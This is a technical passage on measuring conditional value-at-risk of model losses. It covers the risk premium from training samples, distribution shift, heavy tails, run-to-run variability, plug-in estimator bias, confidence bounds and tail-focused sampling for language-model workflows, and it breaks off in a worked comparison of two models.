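For some distributions, the premium never disappears. In *Beyond Expected Profit*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) construct a case of the shop's problem in which demand is either zero or the maximum, and ordering nothing has the same CVaR as ordering the maximum. The rule that minimizes CVaR on past data keeps switching between these two orders from one training set to another, and the probability of each approaches one half as the amount of data grows. Post-sample regret is zero, but the premium approaches a positive constant.

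They also derive the fastest rate at which any rule's regret can shrink under the worst demand distribution on a bounded interval. This worst-case regret can shrink in proportion to 1/√n for average loss but only n^(−1/4) for pooled CVaR, so halving it takes about four times as much data for average loss and 16 times as much for pooled CVaR.

The usual rule sorts the n past demands and orders the amount at one position in the list. The proposed remedy stabilizes the order quantity by averaging the amounts at roughly n^(3/4) neighboring positions, which achieves the best worst-case rate.

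Minimizing pooled CVaR can favor stability too much. In Besbes and Rieger's experiments, rules chosen for the lowest worst-case regret often reduced the premium by raising post-sample regret, and could perform poorly on typical demand distributions. An estimator that ignored its data would have no premium. Besbes and Rieger therefore allow a small increase in worst-case regret and, within that limit, minimize the worst-case post-sample regret. Someone comparing estimators can guard against this problem by reporting the average CVaR next to the pooled CVaR.

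All these results assume that training and test cases come from the same fixed distribution, and they concern decisions described by one number, such as an order quantity. The proof of the split into two nonnegative parts also works for models with any number of parameters, but the rates, the values of K and the 74% to 97% range may not hold for models with more than one.

### When the test cases come from a shifted distribution

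Suppose the training sets come from a distribution P and the test cases from a different distribution Q. If we calculate every CVaR under Q, the regret still splits into the same two nonnegative parts, because the proof does not require P and Q to be the same.

The rates no longer hold under distribution shift. More training data move the estimator toward the best model for P, which may be a poor model for Q. If the estimator converges to a single model that is poor for Q, the premium disappears but the post-sample regret doesn't. With a large shift and plenty of training data, most of the regret will then be post-sample regret, the reverse of the numerical examples above.

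A shift can change the balance between post-sample regret and the premium. Suppose the gamble loses 2 with probability 1/2 in use, up from 1/4 when the sample was drawn. At α = 0.5, the gamble's CVaR rises to 2, while the fixed loss's CVaR stays at 1. The rule chooses the gamble three times in four, so the average CVaR is 1.75. Pooled CVaR is also 1.75, because a threshold of 1 is now optimal for both choices. The shift has therefore raised post-sample regret from 0 to 0.75 and reduced the premium from 0.25 to 0.

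The earlier bound on loss under reweighted data still applies, but the average of the models' CVaRs can replace pooled CVaR when only the test cases change. If no test case becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the estimator's average loss is at most that average. In the example with two training sets, this lowers the limit from 5.5, the pooled CVaR, to 3.5. The earlier rule of dividing α by the largest density ratio bounds pooled CVaR itself. If no test case becomes more than twice as likely, pooled CVaR at α = 0.2 after the shift is at most 6.0, its value at α = 0.1 before the shift.

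Pooled CVaR also bounds the average loss when unlucky training sets become more common, but the bound covers only small changes in the source of the training data, because the density ratios of independent training cases multiply. If each of 100 cases becomes 1.05 times as likely, the whole set becomes about 131 times as likely, and covering that change would require an α below 0.008.

### The heaviest tail among training sets

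When losses have no upper limit, a few unlucky training sets can determine the extreme tail. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, describe each model's tail by a shape parameter, which is larger when the probability of a loss falls more slowly as the loss grows. If the parameter exceeds 1, the expected loss is infinite. They show that the pooled loss has the same shape parameter as the heaviest-tailed model, if that parameter is positive.

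This was already known for a finite number of possible training sets. Haxholli and Lorenzi extend it to infinitely many, provided that the shape parameter varies continuously between training sets and that the point where the models' tails settle into their final pattern stays within a fixed limit.

Suppose 99% of training sets give models whose losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The other 1% give models whose loss exceeds x with probability 1/x, for any x above 1, so their expected loss is infinite. Pooled CVaR is then infinite at every α, although almost every model has a finite CVaR. The heavy-tailed models produce only about 6% of pooled losses above 3, but about 96% of those above 10. A sample of 1,000 pooled losses would contain about one loss above 10 on average, so it could easily miss the heavy tail.

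Haxholli and Lorenzi propose estimating the shape parameter separately for each training set and taking the largest value. Because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, they first average several estimates for each training set. In a simulation where lighter-tailed distributions were centered at higher losses, the usual method, which pools the samples, estimated the shape parameter at about 4 whenever the true value was lower. Their method recovered the true value when it was positive.

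They also fitted Gaussian processes and polynomial models to 1,000 random training sets from one time series. Their method gave larger shape parameters for models that overfitted, while pooling did not. This supports a link between overfitting and heavy tails, though only for two kinds of model on one series. The method also requires fitting an extreme-value model to each tail, which is difficult with few test cases. If the loss has a maximum, as error rate does, pooled CVaR is always finite, but unlucky training sets can still account for most of the losses in the tail.

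### How much results vary between training runs

Predictions for individuals can vary from one training sample to another even when average performance is stable. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) fitted the same model of ovarian cancer risk to 100 different random samples from one population. With 400 patients per sample, the middle 95% of risk estimates for a new patient spanned 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 patients per sample, they spanned 0.04.

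If doctors recommended surgery at an estimated risk of 0.1 or more, an average of 6% of the models trained on 400 patients would disagree with the majority about a given patient, compared with 1% of the models trained on 10,000. Measures over the whole population stayed fairly stable at every training size. The CVaR of the models' average losses would probably miss most of this disagreement, since it averages over patients first. Pooled CVaR could detect it if the unstable predictions also produced large losses.

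Performance averaged over the population can also vary from one training set to another. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, studied the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and actual risks agree and falls well below 1 when a model overfits. Researchers commonly choose a training size that gives an average slope of 0.9. Pavlou and colleagues found that at this size, the probability of getting a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 can still be low, especially with few predictors. They suggest choosing a size that makes this probability at least, say, 80%. Like VaR, this criterion limits how often training goes badly but not how severe the failures are.

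Random choices during training can affect a model's performance even when the data stay the same. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, training each model 100 times with different random seeds. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Of the 122 performance distributions they analyzed for shape, 71 differed from a normal distribution by a statistical test, and 39 differed substantially. All but two of those 39 came from forecasting. A mean and standard deviation can therefore misrepresent the worst runs.

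Forecasting models averaged 2.83 unusually bad runs per 100, compared with 1.0 for image classifiers. In forecasting, models with better average performance had a narrower range of results (a correlation of about 0.42), but image classifiers showed no clear relationship. With longer training, the gap between one image classifier's best and worst runs fell from 11.0 percentage points of accuracy after 10 passes through the data to 1.2 points after 200. For a forecasting model called Autoformer, the gap in error tripled between the first pass and the tenth.

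Coakley and Gundersen considered CVaR but counted outliers instead, because CVaR depends on the scale of the loss and they wanted to compare tasks with different scales. This isn't a problem when comparing two estimators on the same task with the same loss. Outlier counts also have a drawback, because they define an outlier relative to the spread of the model's own runs. When the other runs are widely scattered, a run must be worse to count as an outlier. In forecasting, smaller models had the narrower range in 111 of 138 comparisons, but larger models had fewer bad outliers in 78 of the 125 comparisons without a tie.

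Researchers have applied CVaR across training runs since at least 2019, when Chan, Fishman and colleagues published *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called a policy, by rewarding it for good results. The paper's "Risk across Runs" is the CVaR of final performance over independent training runs, which corresponds to the CVaR of average losses in the example with two training sets. The researchers ran five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks, and analyzed four others with 5 runs on each of 60 Atari games.

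The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On the control tasks, SAC and TD3 had similar medians, but SAC did better on every measure of reliability during training. But with only 5 runs per game, CVaR at any α up to 0.2 is the result of the worst run. Averaging ranks over 60 games reduces this noise but does not give a good estimate for any one game. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on the same measures. It uses CVaR across repeated trials of a fixed policy, but compares training runs by the spread of their middle half, which excludes the worst quarter.

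Rare training failures can change which estimator has the better average. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher, but it occasionally failed badly, which left BERT with a slightly better mean. A single split of the data into training and test sets ranked BERT first in only 24% of repetitions, and adding test data didn't help. Averaging over 20 splits raised this to 56%, which is still only slightly better than chance. The increase shows that one training run usually misses failures that affect the mean, and these failures would affect CVaR across runs even more.

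### A protocol for repeated training

To measure all three kinds of CVaR, an evaluator needs many training sets and one large test set. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a similar design for simulations, with repeated training samples and a large independent validation sample. With 50,000 labeled cases, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the loss, α and the training size that developers will have in practice, such as 300 cases.
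2. Set aside 20,000 cases for testing, and divide the other 30,000 into 100 training sets that share no cases.
3. Run the whole estimator on each training set with a new random seed. Eve and colleagues count tuning and early stopping as part of the estimator, so these steps must use only the 300 training cases.
4. Record the loss of every model on every test case.
5. Compute the CVaR of all the losses together, the average of the models' CVaRs, and the CVaR of their average losses. Subtracting the average of the CVaRs from the pooled CVaR gives an estimate of the sample-risk premium.
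6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole training runs, as Chan and colleagues do, along with the test cases.

Resampling the two million losses individually would overstate the precision, since they come from only 100 models. The number of runs also limits which α is practical. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of the unluckiest 5% of training sets, while 100 runs have a chance of about 0.6%. Skewed results make the problem worse, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) notes that skewness and multiple peaks affect the reliability of quantile estimates over training runs.

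Using the same training sets and test cases helps when comparing two estimators, because neither then gains from easier data. Training each estimator several times on the same data with new seeds can also show how much of the variation comes from the seed. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) makes this comparison with 100 retrainings at training sizes of 500 and 5,000.

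### Why resampling one small dataset understates the variation

An evaluator with only a few hundred cases can't draw 100 separate training sets. Evaluators usually split the same dataset at random many times instead, training on 80% and testing on the rest. Any two of these training sets share about 80% of their cases, so the models are more alike than models trained on separately drawn datasets.

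Suppose an estimator predicts the average of its training cases. Across random 80% subsets of one dataset, its prediction has only a fifth of the variance it would have across fresh training sets of the same size, so the standard deviation is about 45% of the correct one. The ratio will differ for other estimators, but training on subsets that share cases leaves out part of the variation that pooled CVaR should capture.

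More repetitions don't solve this. If K divisions of a dataset each give a test score with variance σ², and any two scores have covariance τ, the variance of their average is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K.

As K grows, this approaches τ instead of zero, because all the divisions depend on the same dataset. Even so, in simulations by Eve and colleagues, 200 divisions reduced noise from the test cases as much as a test set 5 to 15 times larger would have, depending on the estimator. But their measure subtracts each model's true average loss, so it excludes variation in how good the models are.

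A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the original size by picking cases at random with replacement. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) cites a recommendation to use the bootstrap to report how much individual predictions vary. For an estimator that predicts an average, the bootstrap gives nearly the right variance, so it avoids most of the understatement that overlapping subsets cause. The evaluator should test each model only on cases outside its training set.

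Resampling, like reweighting, cannot add a kind of case that the dataset lacks. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a random dataset of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing none with the condition. If it has none, the estimated pooled CVaR will omit the model's losses on such patients.

An evaluator can instead divide 400 cases into five training sets of 60 that share no cases, and keep 100 for testing. The results then describe an estimator trained on 60 cases, which will usually vary more than one trained on 300. Five runs are also too few to estimate a small tail, though they can still reveal gross instability that overlapping subsets would hide.

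## Estimating CVaR from a small test set

An evaluator with one fitted model and one test set has to estimate the model's CVaR from its losses on that set. This estimate is noisier than the average loss on the same cases because it depends mainly on the few worst ones. This section treats the model as fixed, so variation between training sets would add to the noise described here.

### The plug-in estimate

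The usual method treats the test set as if it were the whole distribution. For n losses, the evaluator does the following:

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
2. Compute αn, the size of the tail, and call its whole part k.
3. Add up the k largest losses.
4. If αn isn't a whole number, add the next loss multiplied by the leftover fraction, αn − k.
5. Divide the total by αn.

With 50 cases and α = 0.05, the tail holds 2.5 cases. If the three largest losses are 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0, the estimate is (4.0 + 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 2.5 = 3.2. Rounding the tail to two cases would give 3.5, and rounding it to three would give 3.0. When αn is 1 or less, the estimate is the largest loss in the test set.

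Banks apply the same formula to past returns and call it "historical simulation". The European Banking Authority specifies it with the fractional term included, according to *Historical Simulation Systematically Underestimates the Expected Shortfall* (García-Risueño, 2025). The result equals the minimum formula for CVaR with the expectation replaced by the average over the test set, which is the form most proofs use.

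### Why about αn cases carry most of the information

Suppose 95% of cases have a loss of zero, and the losses on the other 5% vary between 0 and a maximum B. CVaR at α = 0.05 is then the average loss over that 5%. In a test set of 200, only about ten cases come from that group, so estimating CVaR is as hard as estimating an ordinary average from ten cases. The other 190 help locate where the worst 5% begins but carry no information about how large its losses are.

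Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, calls αn the effective tail sample size. For losses between 0 and B, the ordinary sampling error in CVaR is of order B/√(αn) in the worst case, and no estimation method can improve on that order. For the mean, the error is of order B/√n.

Mansouri also showed that changing one loss moves the plug-in estimate by at most B/(αn), or by at most B if αn is below 1. The estimate moves by the full amount when every loss is 0 and one of them becomes B. With 200 cases and α = 0.05, a wrong label or corrupted file can therefore move the CVaR estimate by up to a tenth of the maximum loss, but the mean by at most 1/200 of it.

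This sensitivity makes a published CVaR less accurate when the test records are confidential. Differential privacy is a rule that limits how much any one record may affect a published result, and publishers usually satisfy it by adding random noise scaled to the largest effect one record can have. Mansouri proved that the rule makes an error of order B/(αn), divided by the parameter that sets the strength of privacy, unavoidable. A hospital that publishes a private CVaR at α = 0.05 therefore adds about 20 times as much noise as it would to a private mean.

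### Why the estimate is too low on average

The minimum formula gives a short proof that the plug-in estimate is biased downward. Define, for any threshold t,

F̂(t) = t + (1/(αn)) Σ (Lᵢ − t)₊,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the test losses. The plug-in estimate is the smallest value of F̂(t) over all t.

1. Fix t at the true VaR. The average of F̂(VaR) over all possible test sets is VaR + E[(L − VaR)₊]/α, which is the true CVaR.
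2. On any particular test set, the minimum of F̂ is at most F̂(VaR).
3. Averaging over test sets, the plug-in estimate is therefore at most the true CVaR.

The bias comes from choosing the threshold to suit the sample. It disappears only if the true VaR minimizes F̂ on essentially every test set.

A similar argument shows that the average estimate never falls as the test set grows. With n + 1 cases, F̂(t) is the average of the n + 1 versions that each leave out one case. The minimum of an average is at least the average of the separate minimums, so the estimate from n + 1 cases is, on average, at least as high as the estimate from n cases.

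García-Risueño fitted a distribution to the daily returns of a corporate bond, drew half a million artificial datasets from it at each of many sample sizes, and computed CVaR at α = 0.025 for each dataset. The average estimate rose steadily with sample size. It was still far from its final level below 100 observations, where the tail contains fewer than 2.5 cases. The ordinary average of the same data showed no trend with sample size.

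His remedy is to fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the sample and compute CVaR from the fitted curve, which assigns some probability to losses worse than any observed. On the artificial bond data, this estimate was closer to the true value, especially in small samples. But the test favored the method because he fitted the same family of distributions that had generated the data. An evaluator of a learned model rarely knows which family the losses follow, and ten tail cases are too few to identify it.

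### The standard error

Near the true VaR, the function in the minimum formula is almost flat. A small error in locating the threshold therefore has little effect, and in a large sample the plug-in estimate behaves like F̂(VaR), which is an ordinary average of independent terms. Its standard error is

sd((L − VaR)₊) / (α√n).

In practice, the evaluator substitutes the sample VaR and standard deviation. *Parametric measures of variability induced by risk measures* (2020) tested large-sample results of this kind on related quantities built from CVaR. Its simulations at the 10% level with normal and moderately heavy-tailed losses agreed with the normal distribution that the theory predicts.

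Losses with an exponential distribution of mean 1 make a convenient example, because everything about them can be calculated exactly. At α = 0.05, VaR is ln 20, or 2.996. Beyond any threshold, the excess of an exponential loss again has mean 1, so CVaR is 3.996. When αn is a whole number k, the plug-in estimate averages

1 + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + ... + 1/n.

| Test cases | Cases in the tail | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Standard error by the formula | Standard error of the mean |
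|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.60 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 10 | 3.949 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.991 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

With 200 cases, the bias of −0.047 is small compared with the standard error of 0.44. A typical 95% interval would run from about 3.1 to 4.8. In this example, the bias shrinks roughly as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, so noise is the larger problem at every size in the table.

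To bring the standard error of CVaR down to the mean's 0.07, the evaluator would need 7,800 cases, 39 times as many. But CVaR is about four times as large as the mean, so comparing absolute errors somewhat overstates how much harder it is to estimate. As a percentage of the quantity estimated, the standard errors at 200 cases are 11% for CVaR and 7% for the mean, and about 490 cases would bring CVaR's error down to 7%.

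### When the standard error fails

The formula is least reliable when the tail holds only a few cases, because the estimate and its standard error both depend on the same few losses. With 20 exponential losses, the estimate is the largest loss, and the estimated standard error depends only on the gap between the largest and the second largest. Half the time, this standard error is below about 0.7, although the estimate's true standard deviation is 1.26. The estimate is also skewed. About 69% of such test sets give a CVaR below the true one, and some of the rest give one far above it.

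If a classifier gets all 100 test cases right, its estimated CVaR and estimated standard error are both zero. But a classifier with a true error rate of 3% would also get all 100 right in about 5% of such test sets, and its true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.6.

The normal approximation can also break down in large samples if the edge of the tail falls at a gap between possible losses. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 5% and α = 0.05, so that its CVaR is 1. On 200 cases, the plug-in estimate is the number of errors divided by ten, capped at 1. More than half of test sets give exactly 1, the others give less, and the average is about 0.88. More data makes the estimation error smaller but doesn't make its distribution normal. Bourigault and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by assuming that the cutoff lies strictly inside a group of tied losses, so that small errors in the estimated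 probabilities don't change the cutoff.

Finally, the formula requires the losses in the tail to have a finite variance, which heavy-tailed losses may not have.

### Guarantees for bounded losses

When the loss has a known maximum B, an evaluator can replace the approximate standard error with a limit that holds at every sample size. An error on a five-point rating scale, for example, can't exceed 4. The logistic loss has no maximum unless the evaluator caps the predicted probabilities.

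Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that for bounded losses the probability of a given error in the plug-in estimate falls exponentially with the number of cases. The bound on how far the estimate falls below the true CVaR is proportional to B/√(αn), the order that the effective tail sample size suggests. Brown's bound on overestimation was looser for small α, and Wang and Gao tightened it in 2010.

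Brown's proof requires continuous losses, so it doesn't cover right-or-wrong scoring or any other loss with ties. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) notes that Wang and Gao's proof appears to need the same condition without stating it. The paper gives a simpler proof for any bounded loss, starting from the formula for CVaR as an average of VaR over tail fractions.

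*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) obtains a tighter limit by writing CVaR as an ordinary average. Each case gets a new score Y, which is L/α if the case is in the tail and 0 otherwise, with tied cases at the edge split as before. The expected value of Y is the CVaR of L. Because Y never exceeds B/α, its variance is at most B × CVaR/α, so the average of n such scores has a standard error of at most √(B × CVaR/(αn)). This bound is much smaller than B/√(αn) when CVaR is well below the maximum loss.

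The evaluator can't compute Y exactly, because the true edge of the tail is unknown, and the full result includes an allowance for this. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true CVaR C and the plug-in estimate Ĉ satisfy

C − Ĉ ≤ max(√(12Cx/5), 3x) + C(√(x/2) + x/3), where x = ln(1/δ)/(αn).

C appears on both sides, so the evaluator solves for the largest C that satisfies the inequality. With 2,000 cases, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, an estimate of 0.10 gives an upper limit of about 0.31. This guaranteed limit is roughly twice the one from the normal approximation, which would be about 0.15 or lower. With much less data, the inequality gives no useful limit. Even if every observed loss is zero, it cannot rule out a CVaR of 1 with fewer than about 420 cases.

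Mhammedi and colleagues also cover losses without a maximum, if very large losses are about as rare as under a normal or exponential distribution. For such losses, the width of the limits grows with 1/α instead of 1/√α, but they conjecture that this can be improved. For heavier tails, Mulumudi and colleagues cut off the losses at a chosen level and bound the effect of the cut separately.

### An upper limit from a confidence band

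Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, use a different method that allows ties and needs no lower limit on the loss. The method starts from a confidence band, a range that contains the whole cumulative distribution function with a stated probability. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of losses above t exceeds the share in the test set by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for every t at once. This one-sided version requires δ ≤ 0.5.

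The worst distribution inside the band moves a share ε of the probability to the maximum loss B, so the earlier limit for a substitute loss applies, with the test set as the substitute. If ε is less than α, the true CVaR is at most

(ε/α)B + (1 − ε/α) × (plug-in CVaR at α − ε).

If ε is at least α, the maximum loss fills the whole tail, and the limit is B, which the evaluator knew already. A useful limit requires ε < α, or

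n > ln(1/δ)/(2α²).

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the upper limit on CVaR first drops below B at 150 cases for α = 0.1, 600 for α = 0.05, and about 15,000 for α = 0.01. Even with 2,000 cases at α = 0.05, ε is 0.027, and the limit is at least 0.55B if every observed loss is zero. Lowering that minimum to 0.1B takes 60,000 cases.

The limit is loose because the band has the same width everywhere, even though estimates of small tail probabilities have much less sampling error than estimates of probabilities near one half. If all 2,000 observed losses are zero, an exact binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of cases have any loss. CVaR at α = 0.05 is then at most 0.03B, far below the band's limit of 0.55B. In the earlier example with an estimate of 0.10, the band gives an upper limit between 0.59 and 0.65, depending on how the losses are spread within the tail.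 The limit from Mhammedi and colleagues is 0.31.

| Method | Limits on the loss it needs | Allows ties | Width of the upper limit, for small α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Lower and upper | No | Proportional to 1/√α |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | Upper only | Yes | Proportional to 1/α |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | Lower and upper | Yes | Proportional to √(CVaR/α) |

Thomas and Learned-Miller nevertheless found their upper limit significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their numerical comparisons, and they proved that their lower limit is always tighter. Their paper states that the upper limit on CVaR does not depend on the largest possible value, which Thomas (2020) corrects to the smallest in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The correction matters for model evaluation because the method's advantage is greatest when extremely low values are possible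 but rare, and most prediction losses cannot fall below zero. The errata also correct a subscript in the paper's integral formula for CVaR.

For right-or-wrong scoring, an evaluator can avoid all these inequalities, because CVaR is then the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. An exact binomial upper limit on the error rate therefore also gives an upper limit on CVaR. With 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the error rate is below about 4.05% with 95% confidence, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is below about 0.81. With 3 errors in 100 cases, the limit on the error rate is above 5%, so CVaR could be as high as 1.

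### Evidence on sample size from finance

Finance researchers met these problems earlier, because regulators were choosing between VaR and CVaR for banks that often had only a year or two of daily returns. In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that CVaR needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy, and they reported the same result in 2005. In a summary of their work, they rated CVaR above VaR on capturing tail risk, consistency with expected utility and subadditivity, but below it on the stability of its estimates. In the exponential example, with 200 losses and α = 0.05, the large-sample standard error is 0.31 for VaR and 0.44 for CVaR, so CVaR needs about twice as many cases to match VaR's accuracy.

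Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, measured the errors by simulation. They drew ten million samples at each size from Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom, and divided each estimate by the true value. The table gives the ranges that contained 99% of these ratios for VaR at α = 0.01 and CVaR at α = 0.025, the two levels that bank regulators were comparing.

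| Degrees of freedom | Observations | CVaR tail cases | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 | 7.5 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.54 to 2.64 |
| 2.5 | 2,500 | 62.5 | 0.82 to 1.28 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| 2.5 | 12,500 | 312.5 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.89 to 1.19 |
| 4 | 300 | 7.5 | 0.69 to 1.85 | 0.66 to 1.73 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 62.5 | 0.86 to 1.19 | 0.86 to 1.20 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 312.5 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 1.08 |

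With 300 observations and the heaviest tails, the CVaR estimate can be about half the true value or more than two and a half times it. The ranges are lopsided, so a symmetric interval of plus or minus a few standard errors is misleading. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that the estimates need about 50 years of daily data, or 12,500 observations, to behave as large-sample theory predicts. They call risk forecasts at common sample sizes virtually indistinguishable from random noise. That description is too strong for the distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, where the standard error of CVaR at 300 observations is 19% of the true value.

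With the heavier tails and 300 observations, their CVaR estimates average 1.01 times the true value, which seems to contradict the downward bias. This is probably because their formula has no fractional term. It averages the 7 worst losses when the tail should hold 7.5, which raises the estimate by slightly more than the bias lowers it.

Whether CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR also depends on whether the two are compared at the same α. Danielsson and Zhou derived the ratio of CVaR's relative variance to VaR's for small tails. At the same α, the ratio is 2(ν − 1)/(ν − 2), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom and must exceed 2, so CVaR needs three times as much data as VaR when ν = 4 and four times as much when ν = 3. At the regulators' two levels, CVaR uses a tail 2.5 times as large as VaR's, and the ratio at ν = 4 falls to 1.2. In the simulations with 300 observations at ν = 4,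 CVaR was more accurate than VaR. In returns on 7,686 US stocks, CVaR had the higher relative uncertainty only in the largest samples. An evaluator who can choose α can therefore offset much of CVaR's disadvantage by using a larger tail.

Analysts often turn daily returns into ten-day returns by starting a new ten-day window every day, so neighboring windows share nine days. Danielsson and Zhou also proved that with such overlapping windows of H days, the variance of both estimates is H times what it would be if the windows were independent. A single terrible day appears in ten windows and can fill much of the tail. The same happens when a test set contains many frames from one video or many forecasts covering the same storm. The evaluator should then count independent events in the tail, because counting rows would overstate the information.

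### Spending a limited evaluation budget

Sometimes the test losses are not given in advance, and the evaluator can choose which data to collect and concentrate sampling on the tail. In the experiments described earlier, Bourigault and colleagues did this with tail-influence sampling, a method for systems that work in several steps, such as the language models they tested, which review their own answers. A model's replies vary at random, so the same question can end well on one run and badly on another, and each question has its own CVaR across runs.

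Most runs of the full workflow never reach the steps where the worst outcomes arise, so a plug-in estimate needs many runs. The evaluator can instead write the prompt for any intermediate step directly, for example by showing the model a question with a wrong answer already filled in at low confidence and asking it to reconsider. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, ten possible answers and nine confidence levels give 90 such prompts per question, plus the opening one. The evaluator samples replies to each prompt to estimate the probabilities of moving from one answer and confidence level to another, then uses them to calculate the distribution of final scores without running the workflow from start to finish. A prompt that can recur at several steps needs only one set of samples.

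Some prompts affect the tail much more than others. If q is the score at the edge of the tail, CVaR for scores equals q minus the average shortfall below q, divided by α. A reply matters only as far as it changes that expected shortfall. The influence of a prompt, σ, is the standard deviation of this effect across the replies it can produce, counting every step at which the prompt might come up. With n_g samples from prompt g, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

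Σ σ_g²/n_g.

For a fixed total number of replies, the error is smallest when the number sampled from each prompt is proportional to that prompt's influence. Suppose two prompts have influences of 3 and 1, and we can sample 400 replies. An equal split gives an error of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05, while a split of 300 and 100 gives 9/300 + 1/100 = 0.04. The improvement is larger when fewer prompts hold most of the influence. If only one of ten prompts affects the tail, equal sampling has ten times the error of the best allocation.

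The influences are unknown at the start, so the method has to learn them:

1. Draw the same small number of replies from every prompt, as a pilot.
2. Use the pilot to estimate the reply probabilities, the edge of the tail and each prompt's influence.
3. Divide most of the remaining budget in proportion to influence, and spread the rest evenly in case the pilot missed something.
4. Estimate CVaR from the new replies only.

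The method's main weakness is that its pilot can miss rare disasters. If a prompt leads to disaster in 2% of replies, a pilot of 20 replies has a 67% chance of containing no disaster, and the method will then give that prompt too few samples. Bourigault and colleagues therefore added an "anchored" version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow is expected to reach each prompt.

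In a controlled test with ten equally visited sources of randomness, the plain method's mean squared error was 16% to 22% of equal sampling's when only one source affected the tail. When all ten mattered equally, its error was four to five times higher than equal sampling's, because it used part of the budget on a pilot and then allocated the rest according to chance differences. On CliffWalking, a simulated task in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside a cliff, the plain method had 41% less error than allocation by visit frequency and 76% less than complete runs with the same budget.

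On 50 MMLU-Pro questions with six calls per run, the plain method did worse than equal sampling for two of six language models. The anchored version had between 5.6% and 9.3% of equal sampling's error across the six, and the lowest error of any method for five of them. Part of this gain came from not sampling prompts that the workflow rarely reaches, since allocation by visit frequency alone also beat the plain method for all six models. The tail scores also reduced the error. When Bourigault and colleagues replaced them with equal shares in the anchored version, the error was clearly higher in 160 of 166 settings across all their tasks, and clearly lower in none.

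On FinQA, the set of questions about company reports, the benefit depended on the model and the length of the workflow. At the larger budgets, the anchored version's error for Phi-4-mini was 68% to 88% of the error of complete runs with three calls per run, and 29% to 64% with six. For Qwen3-4B with three calls, complete runs were better at the larger budgets. Qwen3-4B's replies hardly varied, so the pilots seldom contained the rare errors that the method needs to find.

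The pilot can also show whether tail-based sampling is worth using. For each question, Bourigault and colleagues compare each prompt's share of influence on CVaR with its share of influence on the mean, then take half the sum of the absolute differences. If the median across questions is at least 0.21, they recommend the anchored tail version. Otherwise, they recommend the same blend but with influence on the mean. In 141 of 148 settings, the method chosen by this rule was at least as good as the other.

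These comparisons count replies drawn from stored distributions and leave out the money and computing time needed for live model calls. The method also reduces uncertainty only about each question's own CVaR. With 50 questions, a CVaR over the worst 10% of questions would still average only five of them, however many replies the evaluator collected for each.

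## Whether a small test set can rank two models by CVaR

A test set too small to measure either model's CVaR well can sometimes still show which model has the lower one. If both models do badly on the same cases, their CVaR estimates share much of their sampling error, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shared error.

### Comparing two models case by case

To compare models H and J, an evaluator first gives each test case a score for each model:

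Zᵢ = t + (Lᵢ − t)₊/α,

where Lᵢ is the model's loss on case i and t is its VaR on the test set. The average score is the plug-in estimate of CVaR. Subtracting J's score from H's gives a difference Dᵢ for each case. The average of these differences is the estimated gap in CVaR, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

Suppose there are 100 cases and α = 0.05. The table shows every case where either model's loss is above 1. Each model's sixth-largest loss is 1, so t = 1 for both.

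| Case | Loss of H | Loss of J | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −20 |
| Other 94 | at most 1 | at most 1 | 0 |

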